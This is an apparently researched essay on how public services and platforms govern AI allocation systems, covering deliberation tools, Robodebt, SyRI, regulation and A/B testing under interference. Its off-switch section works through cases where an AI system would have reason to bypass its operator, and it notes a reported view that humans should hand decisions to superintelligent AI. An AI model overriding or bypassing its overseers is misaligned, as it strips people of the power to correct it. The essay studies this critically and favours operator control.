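The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, helps small groups write a joint statement. About five people each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to revise it.

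More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also gave weight to minority criticisms. The researchers repeated the exercise with about 200 people recruited to resemble the British population. However, the participants never spoke to one another directly, and people can agree on a statement because it is vague. The statements were for research and did not change a law or a deployed system.

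**Citizens' assemblies** give people more time to consider a question. Organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lottery, and the group spends several weekends hearing from experts, discussing the evidence and voting on recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without a filter", but the government later weakened or dropped many of them. Both assemblies dealt with laws rather than an AI system's objective, but a city could ask an assembly how many needless investigations are acceptable for each incorrect welfare claim that a check finds.

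Cities are only beginning to connect these methods to their use of AI. In January 2026, New York's mayor created an Office of Mass Engagement and asked people to judge it by whether public participation changed outcomes. Tang writes that it has mostly mobilised residents behind the mayor's priorities, and proposes using it to listen more systematically. Ten other American cities belong to a network that will explore how AI can help them summarise residents' concerns, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *You Can't Build AI-Ready Cities Without Civic Infrastructure*. So far these are plans, and they don't commit any city to changing how it ranks repairs or benefit files.

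### Which channels have force?

| Channel | Who takes part | What an organised campaign can do | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair requests | People who notice a problem and expect a response | Move a job up the list | Usually only log the request |
| Appeals | People who know about a decision and can contest it | Little, because each case needs its own evidence | Change the decision if the appeal succeeds |
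| Community Notes | Volunteers, a small minority of whom cast most of the ratings | Block a note more easily than publish one | Show the note, under a rule that X can change |
| Open consultation with Polis | Anyone who hears about it and has time | Add many votes, though support from one group is not enough | Nothing, unless it has made a promise |
| Citizens' assembly | People who win a lottery and accept | Lobby the members, but not choose them | Nothing, unless a law or promise requires it |

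The channels that can force a change mostly deal with one decision or one post at a time. Polis and citizens' assemblies can address the underlying rule, but the operator may ignore them. An operator could reduce this problem by committing in advance to respond. For example, a city could promise either to adopt an assembly's limit on false accusations or to explain its refusal publicly before the system goes live.

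Better measurement can't substitute for that commitment. New York's parks department could accurately estimate how much residents of Queens under-report problems and still not move any crews there.

### What if most people will not take part?

Most residents will never join a consultation about a ranking formula, but a random sample can represent people who would never have come forward. This addresses much of the concern an operator might have that public input only represents enthusiasts.

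Suppose 500 people in a town of 100,000 campaign to have their own road repaired first. If 1,000 people take part in an open consultation, including all the campaigners, half of the participants want that road repaired first. A random sample of 1,000 residents would include only about five of the campaigners. It would estimate the share of residents who hold any given opinion to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. The campaigners can still present their case to the people sampled, but they can't dominate the result by turning up in large numbers.

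In practice, people can refuse an invitation. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2020, and someone volunteered from only about 6% of them. The organisers then chose members who matched the population on traits such as age, education and concern about climate change. Matching corrects the imbalances that organisers measure, but people who volunteer for several weekends of discussion may still differ from their neighbours in confidence or trust in government. Paying members, providing childcare and choosing a less demanding format all help.

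A representative group can also leave a minority powerless. If 2% of residents belong to a group the system harms, a random assembly of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. On average it would include two, who could explain the harm but could not outvote the other members. Organisers can reserve more seats for the group, but they must first know it exists and decide how much extra influence it should have. People who set the weights in a social welfare function face the same choice.

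Deliberation creates another gap between the assembly's members and other residents, because the members learn things the others don't. Their conclusions may be wiser than public opinion, but the public hasn't reached them and may reject them. The organisers also influence the result when they choose the question and the experts. For example, an assembly asked only how to make fraud checks fairer can't easily recommend abolishing them.

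A random sample of mothers could consider how much priority ARMMAN should give to those at greatest risk. They couldn't choose its 300 calls every week, but the software could apply their answer until the next sample met. If ARMMAN recruited the sample by phone, it would mostly reach women who answer and would miss many who had stopped listening. Health workers might have to visit those women at home to include them.

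## Who can stop or overrule such a system?

A sample of mothers could tell ARMMAN that its ranking was wrong, but someone with power over the system would still have to change it. AI safety research usually studies the simplest form of this power, in which one person has an off switch.

### Why a machine would accept shutdown

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for one person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

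Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to the person it serves. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision, and she knows whether the action would help her, she will allow it only when it would. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even though its only goal is her welfare. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two options if she always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

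Whether a robot has reason to let a person switch it off depends on how uncertain it is about what she wants and on how good her judgement is. A robot that already knows what she wants gains nothing by letting her decide, and it does worse if she sometimes presses the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

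The off-switch game is helpful even for software that does not reason about its own off switch, such as a program that ranks potholes. It shows that a switch is valuable because the person holding it knows something about the interests at stake that the machine does not.

### When the operator holds the switch

Suppose a ranking system aims to improve the welfare of a platform's readers and proposes changes to their feed. Half of its proposals would each raise the readers' welfare by 6, and the other half would each lower it by 4. The company decides which changes go ahead based only on profit.

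| Changes the company approves | Value to readers if the system waits |
|---|---|
| Only the helpful ones, because those are profitable | 3 |
| All of them, because all are profitable | 1 |
| Only the harmful ones, because the helpful ones reduce profit | −2 |

Acting without permission is still worth 1, so if the company approves everything, its switch adds nothing. If it approves only harmful changes, waiting is the worst option, and a system devoted to the readers would have a reason to bypass the company. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve. Waiting is never the best choice if the person at the switch is, on average, less likely to approve an action the more it is worth. They were modelling people who make mistakes, but the same calculation applies to an operator with opposed interests.

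It would be reckless to build a system that overrode its operator based on what it inferred readers want, because clicks and comparisons can be badly misleading and nobody could correct the system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a "corrigible" system, which defers to legitimate principals, from a "submissive" one, which follows any instruction, however malicious. The paper treats whose interests come first as partly a governance question. It is safer to let the operator stop or overrule the system and to give other people power over the operator.

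Those people also need information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the machine share the same goal but know different things. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that might delete files a user no longer wants. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

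| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking, where the worst outcome is a small failure, and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off if the assistant sometimes doesn't consult her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information can make the assistant consult her less. But if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision.

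In a welfare office, the software contains patterns from thousands of files, and the applicant knows why her income changed in March. The official who signs the decision may know neither the patterns nor the reason for the change. An official who can overrule the software needs both kinds of information to judge when to do so.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies disagreed about a much larger handover. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and distinguished AI that governs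 society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

That distinction is hard to apply to allocation systems. Drawing up a weekly call list is a task, but it also determines who gets help first. The result from Garber and colleagues gives some support to letting a better-informed machine decide, but only if the people and the machine have exactly the same goal, and a population has no single goal.

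### If everyone has some control

Designers could let a system learn from everybody it serves instead of trusting one person with the off switch. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) analyse a robot that works for several people with different goals. The people act first, and the robot infers from their behaviour what each of them wants, then tries to maximise a social welfare function such as their total welfare. Each person may gain by misleading the robot, whereas a single user would have every reason to make her wishes clear.

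Suppose two neighbourhoods share a repair crew for ten days, and the system divides the days between roads and parks by averaging what each neighbourhood seems to want. Northside wants eight days on roads and Southside wants four, so if both show their true preferences, roads get six days. If Northside behaves as though it wants ten, the average rises to seven, which is closer to the eight it wants.

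Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people care little about their own demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards. Under any rule without randomness, somebody will then sometimes gain by misleading the robot, unless the rule lets one person decide or allows only two possible outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues study strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by lying. One example is to follow a randomly chosen person. They show that every such rule works like a menu. Other people's answers determine which outcomes are available to each person, and she gets her favourite of these, so lying can't get her a better one.

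In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm that quickly finds the best misleading demonstration for one widely used family of learning methods. Designers who use these methods therefore cannot rely on a good lie being too hard to work out.

People have less reason to lie when their demonstrations also affect them directly. Suppose each neighbourhood must first live with the division of days it demonstrates. For every day Northside exaggerates, its own division gets worse by a full day, while the shared one improves for Northside by only half a day. Northside therefore gains from lying only if it cares more than twice as much about the shared division as about its own. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when people cared as much about the direct result of their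 own choice as about what the robot did next.

Signals that require people to give something up are harder to fake. A mother gives up a minute of her day to listen to a health message, but almost nothing to press "like". Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Microsoft was able to take it offline because the users training it did not control whether it stayed on.

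### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Operators often say an employee makes the final decision. New York's environment department, for example, uses an AI tool to judge from residents' videos whether a parked car was idling illegally. The department says accepting the tool's recommendation is "still entirely up to the staff", according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026).

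Staff who can overrule a system may rarely do so. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may usually have been right, but Panoptykon also reported that clerks had little time and worried about having to justify a change. The American doctors who could adjust the hospital software's choices likewise did little to correct its bias against Black patients.

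The best evidence that people can overrule such a system when it is wrong comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other evidence.

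In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green argues that requiring human review can make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty software and letting them blame front-line staff for the results. Agencies should have to show that their form of review works before they rely on it. The Allegheny study suggests that some could, but it concerned glaring faults in individual scores. Staff would find it much harder to notice that a model slightly underrates a whole group.

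Reviewers also see only the cases selected for them. New York's child welfare agency conducts about 50,000 investigations a year and can give extra scrutiny to about 3,000, which a model selects by predicted risk of severe harm. A reviewer can find that a selected case is less worrying than the model predicted. But if the model underrates a child in danger, the case stays among the other 47,000 and gets no extra scrutiny. The agency hides the scores from its reviewers and investigators, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). This stops them from trusting a score without question, but also makes it harder for them to report scores that look wrong.

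The same agency uses another model to find families who might need one of 100 housing vouchers. The model's ranking is only one of several ways to identify a family, and a service provider meets the family before offering a voucher. Having another way to identify people protects those the model overlooks, which a final check on its selections can't do.

### Robodebt

The operator can correct everybody's results at once, as X did when it changed how much a reply counts when ranking posts, and as Amsterdam did when it abandoned its welfare pilot. An operator is less likely to act when the error saves it money, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

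Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records gave the government only a total for a longer period, usually a year. In 2015 the government began to compare those records automatically with the income people had reported, and it extended the scheme across the country in 2016. If the two didn't match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

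Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. The system averages her annual earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it records A$1,000 of unreported earnings in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, those earnings would have reduced her benefit to A$50 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits seldom have them.

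Before the scheme, staff checked such mismatches, often by contacting employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. Many people recognised the problem early.

| Date | Who raised the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers, who advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the advice |
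| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, who warned senior officials | The scheme continued |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, who ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The government did not appeal and kept averaging |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who criticised the scheme's fairness and its letters | The government improved some procedures, but the question of legality remained open |
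| June 2017 | A Senate committee, which recommended suspending the scheme | The government refused |
| 2019 | Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, who sued with help from Victoria Legal Aid | The government conceded Amato's case |

Carney's rulings were not the turning point they should have been, because each one settled a single person's debt and tribunal decisions at that level were private. By not appealing, the government also avoided a higher court judgment that would have applied to everyone. It cancelled Masterton's debt after she sued, which left the court little to decide in her case. Amato's case continued, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that her debt was not valid. Days earlier, the government had stopped raising debts from averages alone.

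In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement. The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that ministers and senior officials had failed to make sure the scheme was lawful, and that officials had misled the Ombudsman. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

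The commission made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. It also referred some people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter.

The people who could stop the scheme had promised savings of more than A$1 billion, so each warning threatened their budget. Lawyers, staff, a tribunal and a Senate committee all had relevant information, but none of them could make the government act on it. The software did not resist shutdown, and its formula was simple enough to check by hand.

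### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined work, tax, benefits, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In 2018 civil society organisations and two well-known writers challenged the legislation behind it, and a trade union joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

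The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The state had refused to reveal how the risk model worked, so neither the court nor the people whose data it used could check it, and the court counted this secrecy against the system. The court also noted a risk of discrimination, because officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

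In Australia, the government could end an individual's legal claim by cancelling the debt. It could not have done this to a challenge like the Dutch one, which organisations brought against the legislation itself. But the Dutch ruling came six years after the legislation took effect, and it did not cover cities' own models, such as the one Amsterdam later tested. Courts can also act only when somebody brings a case. The organisations could sue over SyRI because a published law described it, but a mother who has never heard of a call list can't challenge her place on it.

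### Registers and rules for city services

Local Law 35 is meant to solve that problem by requiring New York to list its machine-learning and predictive tools each year. For 2025, 58 agencies took part, and 39 of them reported no tools.

The law relies on agencies to identify their own tools. An official from the city's technology office told a council hearing that his office gives guidance but each agency is responsible for reporting (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). Agencies don't have to disclose what they paid for a tool (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements*, 2024). The state's comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on AI (McDonough, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

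A list also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a tool. A bill before the New York City Council (2025) would create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that could take "corrective action". The office would assess a tool's risks before agencies used it and receive complaints from the public. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) lists the bill as awaiting the mayor's signature.

Helsinki's register usefully goes further by giving residents the names of the officials responsible for each system. MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) presents the register as a good example of what the United Nations now recommends. On 4 November 2026 two UN bodies launched a toolbox for cities that use AI. According to ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, the toolbox's first report sets out an eight-step process, from defining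 the problem to adapting the system after launch, and safeguards that get stricter as the risk increases. Using AI to transcribe a meeting needs only light checks, while using it to decide about housing or benefits calls for an independent review and consultation with the people affected.

The toolbox recommends that officials understand a system well enough to question it, and that they have the time to do so and the authority to depart from its output. These conditions fit the evidence from Poland and Allegheny County. It also recommends that complaints reach someone who can act on them. But cities face no penalty for ignoring this guidance.

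The European Union's AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for benefits. A welfare office that uses such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights, register its use, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule it. The office must suspend the system if there is reason to think it is dangerous. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

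Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 put the date for uses such as welfare as late as 2 December 2027. Under the original timetable, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025.

Neither New York's law nor the AI Act would clearly have covered Robodebt. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which is not machine learning, and the AI Act excludes software that only follows rules people have written. A law about AI can therefore miss a harmful automated system because the system's method is too simple. The Royal Commission's proposal avoids this gap by covering all kinds of automated decisions.

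### Who can overrule a feed?

The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission more power over feeds than any city resident has over a repair ranking. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services create "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public debate, health and fundamental rights. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. These duties cover harm to society as a whole, which one user can't prevent by choosing a feed that isn't based on profiling.

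However, the platform writes the assessment and pays the auditor. It also makes the first judgement about which risks are serious and how much it should reasonably do about them. A platform could describe its ranking as a minor cause of polarisation, and an auditor without an agreed measure of polarisation would struggle to dispute this.

The European Commission can act quickly when a risk is specific. In April 2024 TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching and liking videos. TikTok had not given the Commission a risk assessment beforehand, and the Commission threatened to suspend the scheme because it might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok paused the scheme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

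Ranking systems already in use have been harder to change. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers, not the order of posts. Its demand in November 2026 that TikTok change its algorithm concerns ranking more directly. But a regulator that decides what a feed may promote gains influence over political speech, so it needs courts and elected bodies to check it.

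Regulators and courts often depend on the findings of outside researchers, who cannot stop a system themselves. For years, these researchers had to collect data without the platforms' help, for instance by asking volunteers to install browser extensions. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create security problems, which could delay access. The data can show what a ranking promoted and to whom, but not how a different ranking would have affected people.

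## How can anyone test whether the population is better off?

An operator usually runs an *A/B test* to find out how a different ranking would affect people. The operator gives the new version to a random group, keeps everyone else on the old one and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference between them should come from the new version. But the difference predicts the effect of a full launch only if one person's treatment doesn't change anyone else's outcome, and in a system that serves a whole population, it often does.

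Imagine 10,000 commuters who drive to work on a main road that takes 30 minutes however busy it is. A navigation app finds a shortcut through side streets that takes 25 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 500 cars using it. The company first shows the shortcut to 500 drivers chosen at random, and their commute falls to 26 minutes. It then shows the shortcut to everyone. Drivers keep switching to it until 2,500 cars are using it, when it also takes 30 minutes and no longer saves anyone time.

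| Drivers who see the shortcut | Time on the shortcut | Saving in the A/B test | Average saving for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 10% | 27 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 20% | 29 minutes | 1 minute | 0.2 minutes |
| 100% | 30 minutes | Nobody left to compare | 0 |

The test correctly measured the saving for the 500 drivers, but the company was wrong to assume that the other 9,500 would save as much. Commuters as a group would gain most if the company showed the shortcut to only about one driver in eight. These figures leave out residents of the side streets, who now have 2,500 extra cars passing their homes.

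The cause is interference: each driver who takes the shortcut slows it for the others. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, distinguish two quantities:

result of the A/B test = T(p) − C(p)

effect of a full launch = T(1) − C(0)

Here p is the share of people who get the new version, T(p) is their average outcome, and C(p) is the average outcome of everyone else. Without interference, the two quantities are equal. In the routing example, the A/B test shows a four-minute saving, but the full launch saves no time.

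### Tests that point the wrong way

Interference can also make a helpful change look harmful. During the pandemic, streaming services limited the data each video used, and congestion fell on some networks. Spang and colleagues ran an A/B test of such a limit with Netflix, and the limited videos had 5% lower throughput and 5% more delay than the others. Both groups shared the same links, so the unlimited videos could use the capacity that the limit had freed. The researchers also ran different tests on two similar, busy links, and comparing the links confirmed that the limit reduced congestion.

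A city whose districts share repair crews could be misled in a similar way. Suppose a new ranking draws crews towards the half of the city that is testing it. The average wait there falls from ten days to eight, while in the other half it rises from ten days to twelve. The A/B test shows waits four days shorter under the new ranking, but the city's average wait is still ten days.

In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) show that a test of higher prices can suggest that profits will fall when a full launch would raise them. They fitted their model to published estimates for Airbnb, a website where people rent out homes, and every market they examined was susceptible to this kind of error. They also cite research in which a test of two recommendation algorithms made the worse one look better because both learned from the same data. For example, if a new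 feed gets people to try unfamiliar posts, the old feed also learns which of those posts people like.

### Randomising places or days instead of people

One solution is a cluster randomised trial, in which each cluster might be a district or a network of friends. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how Meta and LinkedIn have used software to find clusters in their social networks. The method works best when people have many connections within their cluster and few outside it. It would reduce interference in tests of feeds, but it makes individual consent harder to get.

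*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) uses an Airbnb experiment to measure how much the choice of method matters. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb charged higher fees on some homes than on others. The researchers grouped 2.6 million homes into clusters that guests tended to view in the same search. They assigned fees home by home in a random quarter of the clusters and set a single fee level for each cluster in the rest.

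| How the researchers assigned fees | Homes | Bookings lost per home | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home by home | 647,377 | 0.345 | 0.013 |
| Cluster by cluster | 1,955,405 | 0.277 | 0.012 |

Interference caused about 20% of the loss in the first row, give or take nine percentage points. A guest put off by a higher fee could book a similar home with a lower fee, so the test recorded a lost booking in one group and an extra booking in the other. If every fee had risen, that guest would have had no cheaper home to switch to. The true bias may be larger than 20%, since some guests compare homes in different clusters.

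The standard errors show what clustering costs. The second group had three times as many homes, but its estimate was hardly more precise. Members of a cluster resemble each other, so each additional member provides less new information. A common approximation is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 100 districts of 100 people and a ρ of 0.05, a trial of 10,000 people is about as informative as an ordinary trial of 1,680. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) recovers some precision by using data from before the experiment to account for differences that already existed. If past and present outcomes have a correlation of 0.7, this can cut the variance roughly in half.

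A *switchback* experiment instead moves the whole population back and forth between the old and new versions. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) explains that this suits queues and traffic because the congestion one person causes soon clears. Google used the design to test almost the reverse of the invented shortcut. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports that Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each of ten American cities. It alternated daily between the new and old routing for six months and changed its recommendations for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by 0.35% across all the affected roads, including those that took the diverted cars.

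An A/B test on individual drivers would have missed much of this benefit, because people who kept their usual route or didn't use the app also had clearer roads. But measuring speeds doesn't account for noise or danger to people who live on the streets that received more cars. Precision is also limited, because six months gives only about 180 days per city to compare, however many trips people make. Switchbacks also work poorly when effects last, for example when people keep following accounts an algorithm introduced.

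Many operators already release changes in stages, and Spang and colleagues suggest using the stages to look for interference. In the routing example, the saving would shrink from four minutes to three as the share of drivers rose from 5% to 10%, which would warn the company before the full launch. But the saving might also change between stages because of the season. Choosing at random which districts go next helps to separate seasonal effects from interference, because the districts still waiting show what would have happened without the new version. The estimate is less precise than in a trial that keeps half the districts in each group throughout, because few districts have the new version at the start and few are without it at the end.

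### Why harm to a small group escapes notice

Even without interference, a trial that is large enough for the whole population can be far too small for a minority. For a simple comparison of two groups with n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, at the usual 5% threshold. A trial of 10,000 people split evenly can detect an effect of about 0.06. A group that forms 2% of the sample has only 100 people on each side, so the effect on that group must be about 0.40, or seven times as large.

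Suppose a new system helps most people by 0.07 standard deviations and harms this group by 0.2. The overall average rises by about 0.065, so the trial will probably look like a success. It has only about a 29% chance of detecting the harm to the group. Even if the trial measured zero effect on the group, the data would be compatible with a harm of up to 0.28, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the system is safe for them. Detecting an effect of 0.06 in the group would require 10,000 members, which means a trial of 500,000 people if the operator recruited from the general population.

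*Oversampling* means recruiting more of the group than its share of the population. If 2,000 of the 10,000 participants came from the group, the smallest detectable effect for the group would fall from 0.40 to about 0.13. The operator would then reduce the group's weight to 2% when calculating the population average, and the smallest detectable effect for the average would rise only from 0.056 to 0.061. But oversampling requires the operator to know who belongs to the group.

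Researchers can also pool several trials. Five trials with 200 members of the group in each could together detect an effect as small as 0.18 standard deviations, if they tested similar changes and defined the group and the outcome the same way. Stray and colleagues pooled their five new feed algorithms for a similar reason. A simple comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations for one algorithm with about 1,400 users, and about 0.06 for all five together. The researchers also compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, which helped them detect an even smaller effect. However, a pooled average can hide differences between the algorithms.

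Checking many groups, however, raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks at the 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system harms nobody. An operator should therefore name in advance the groups it is most worried about, and treat signs of harm in other groups as reasons for a further test.

A targeted audit looks for harm directly, for example by running a welfare model on thousands of files from one group or visiting a random sample of the people it passed over. The researchers who found racial bias in American hospital software compared the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score, so they didn't need a trial. Audits like these can show that a system underrates a group's needs, but usually not how much better off the group would be under a different system.

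### Estimating results from old records

Trials take time, so operators often try to work out from old records how a new policy would have performed. This is *off-policy evaluation*. One common method gives each past case a weight:

weight = chance of that decision under the new policy / chance under the old policy

Suppose a health programme called 100 of 1,000 similar mothers at random. Sixty of those 100 listened to its messages the next week, as did 270 of the other 900. A new policy would call half of the mothers, so each mother who was called counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each of the others counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The estimated listening rate under the new policy is (60 × 5 + 270 × 0.56)/1,000, or about 45%, compared with 33% under the old one.

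The method fails if the old policy never made a decision that the new one would make. A strict ranking often causes this, because women far down the list never get a call, so the records can't show how they would have responded. If the old policy called such women one time in a thousand and the new one would call half of them, each recorded call counts 500 times, and a few women can determine the result. The estimate is also biased if health workers chose whom to call for reasons they didn't record, such as how interested a woman had sounded. The method also usually ignores interference, so it can't use records from when 500 drivers took the shortcut to show how long it takes with 2,500.

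Training a system to maximise the estimate may also lead it to favour policies whose results the estimate exaggerates. Verma and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to train the decision-focused version of SAHELI, so the randomised trial that followed was an important check. An operator can make future estimates more reliable by leaving some decisions to chance. If ARMMAN gave 15 of its 300 weekly calls by lottery, every mother would have some chance of a call, though some of those 15 calls would probably do less good.

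### Keeping some people on the old system

Some effects, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes, take longer to appear than a trial lasts. To detect them, an operator can keep a *long-term holdout*, a small random group that stays on the old version for months or years after everyone else has switched to the new one.

A holdout doesn't remove interference. If Netflix limited the data for 95% of its videos, the remaining 5% could use the freed capacity and look better off, even if the limit had improved the service for everyone. People who keep an old feed still read posts by writers who have adapted to the new one. Holding back a whole region reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare. The operator also has to count the people who leave, because their absence can make the average look better, as in the invented phone line example.

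Holdouts are harder to justify when the new system provides something people need. A platform can leave a few readers on an old ranking without harming them much, but a health programme that has good evidence of a benefit shouldn't withhold it for years to estimate it more precisely.

### Clicks, satisfaction or health?

A well-designed trial can still measure the wrong outcome. Proxies such as clicks and listening are popular because computers record them immediately for everyone. Results such as health take longer to appear and cost more to measure. ARMMAN's later trial surveyed only about 1,550 of its 34,453 women, which, by the formula above, raised the smallest reliably detectable effect from about 0.03 standard deviations to 0.14.

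Reported satisfaction can reveal things that a proxy misses, and measuring it needn't take many questions. Stray and colleagues put one survey question a week into people's feeds. But people who answer may differ from those who don't, and a system can also change what people want or harm them without their noticing.

A sensible compromise is to record the proxy for everyone and measure the final result in a random sample that includes extra people from at-risk groups. The operator can then check whether changes that raise the proxy also improve the result. The operator should repeat the check after launch, because a system trained to raise listening may do so in ways that don't make anybody healthier.

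### Testing language models as allocators

Lukk (2026) notes in *FairFund-Bench* that language models are being considered for decisions about lending, housing and welfare. Researchers have mostly tested them with invented or simulated recipients, which avoids experimenting on people in need.

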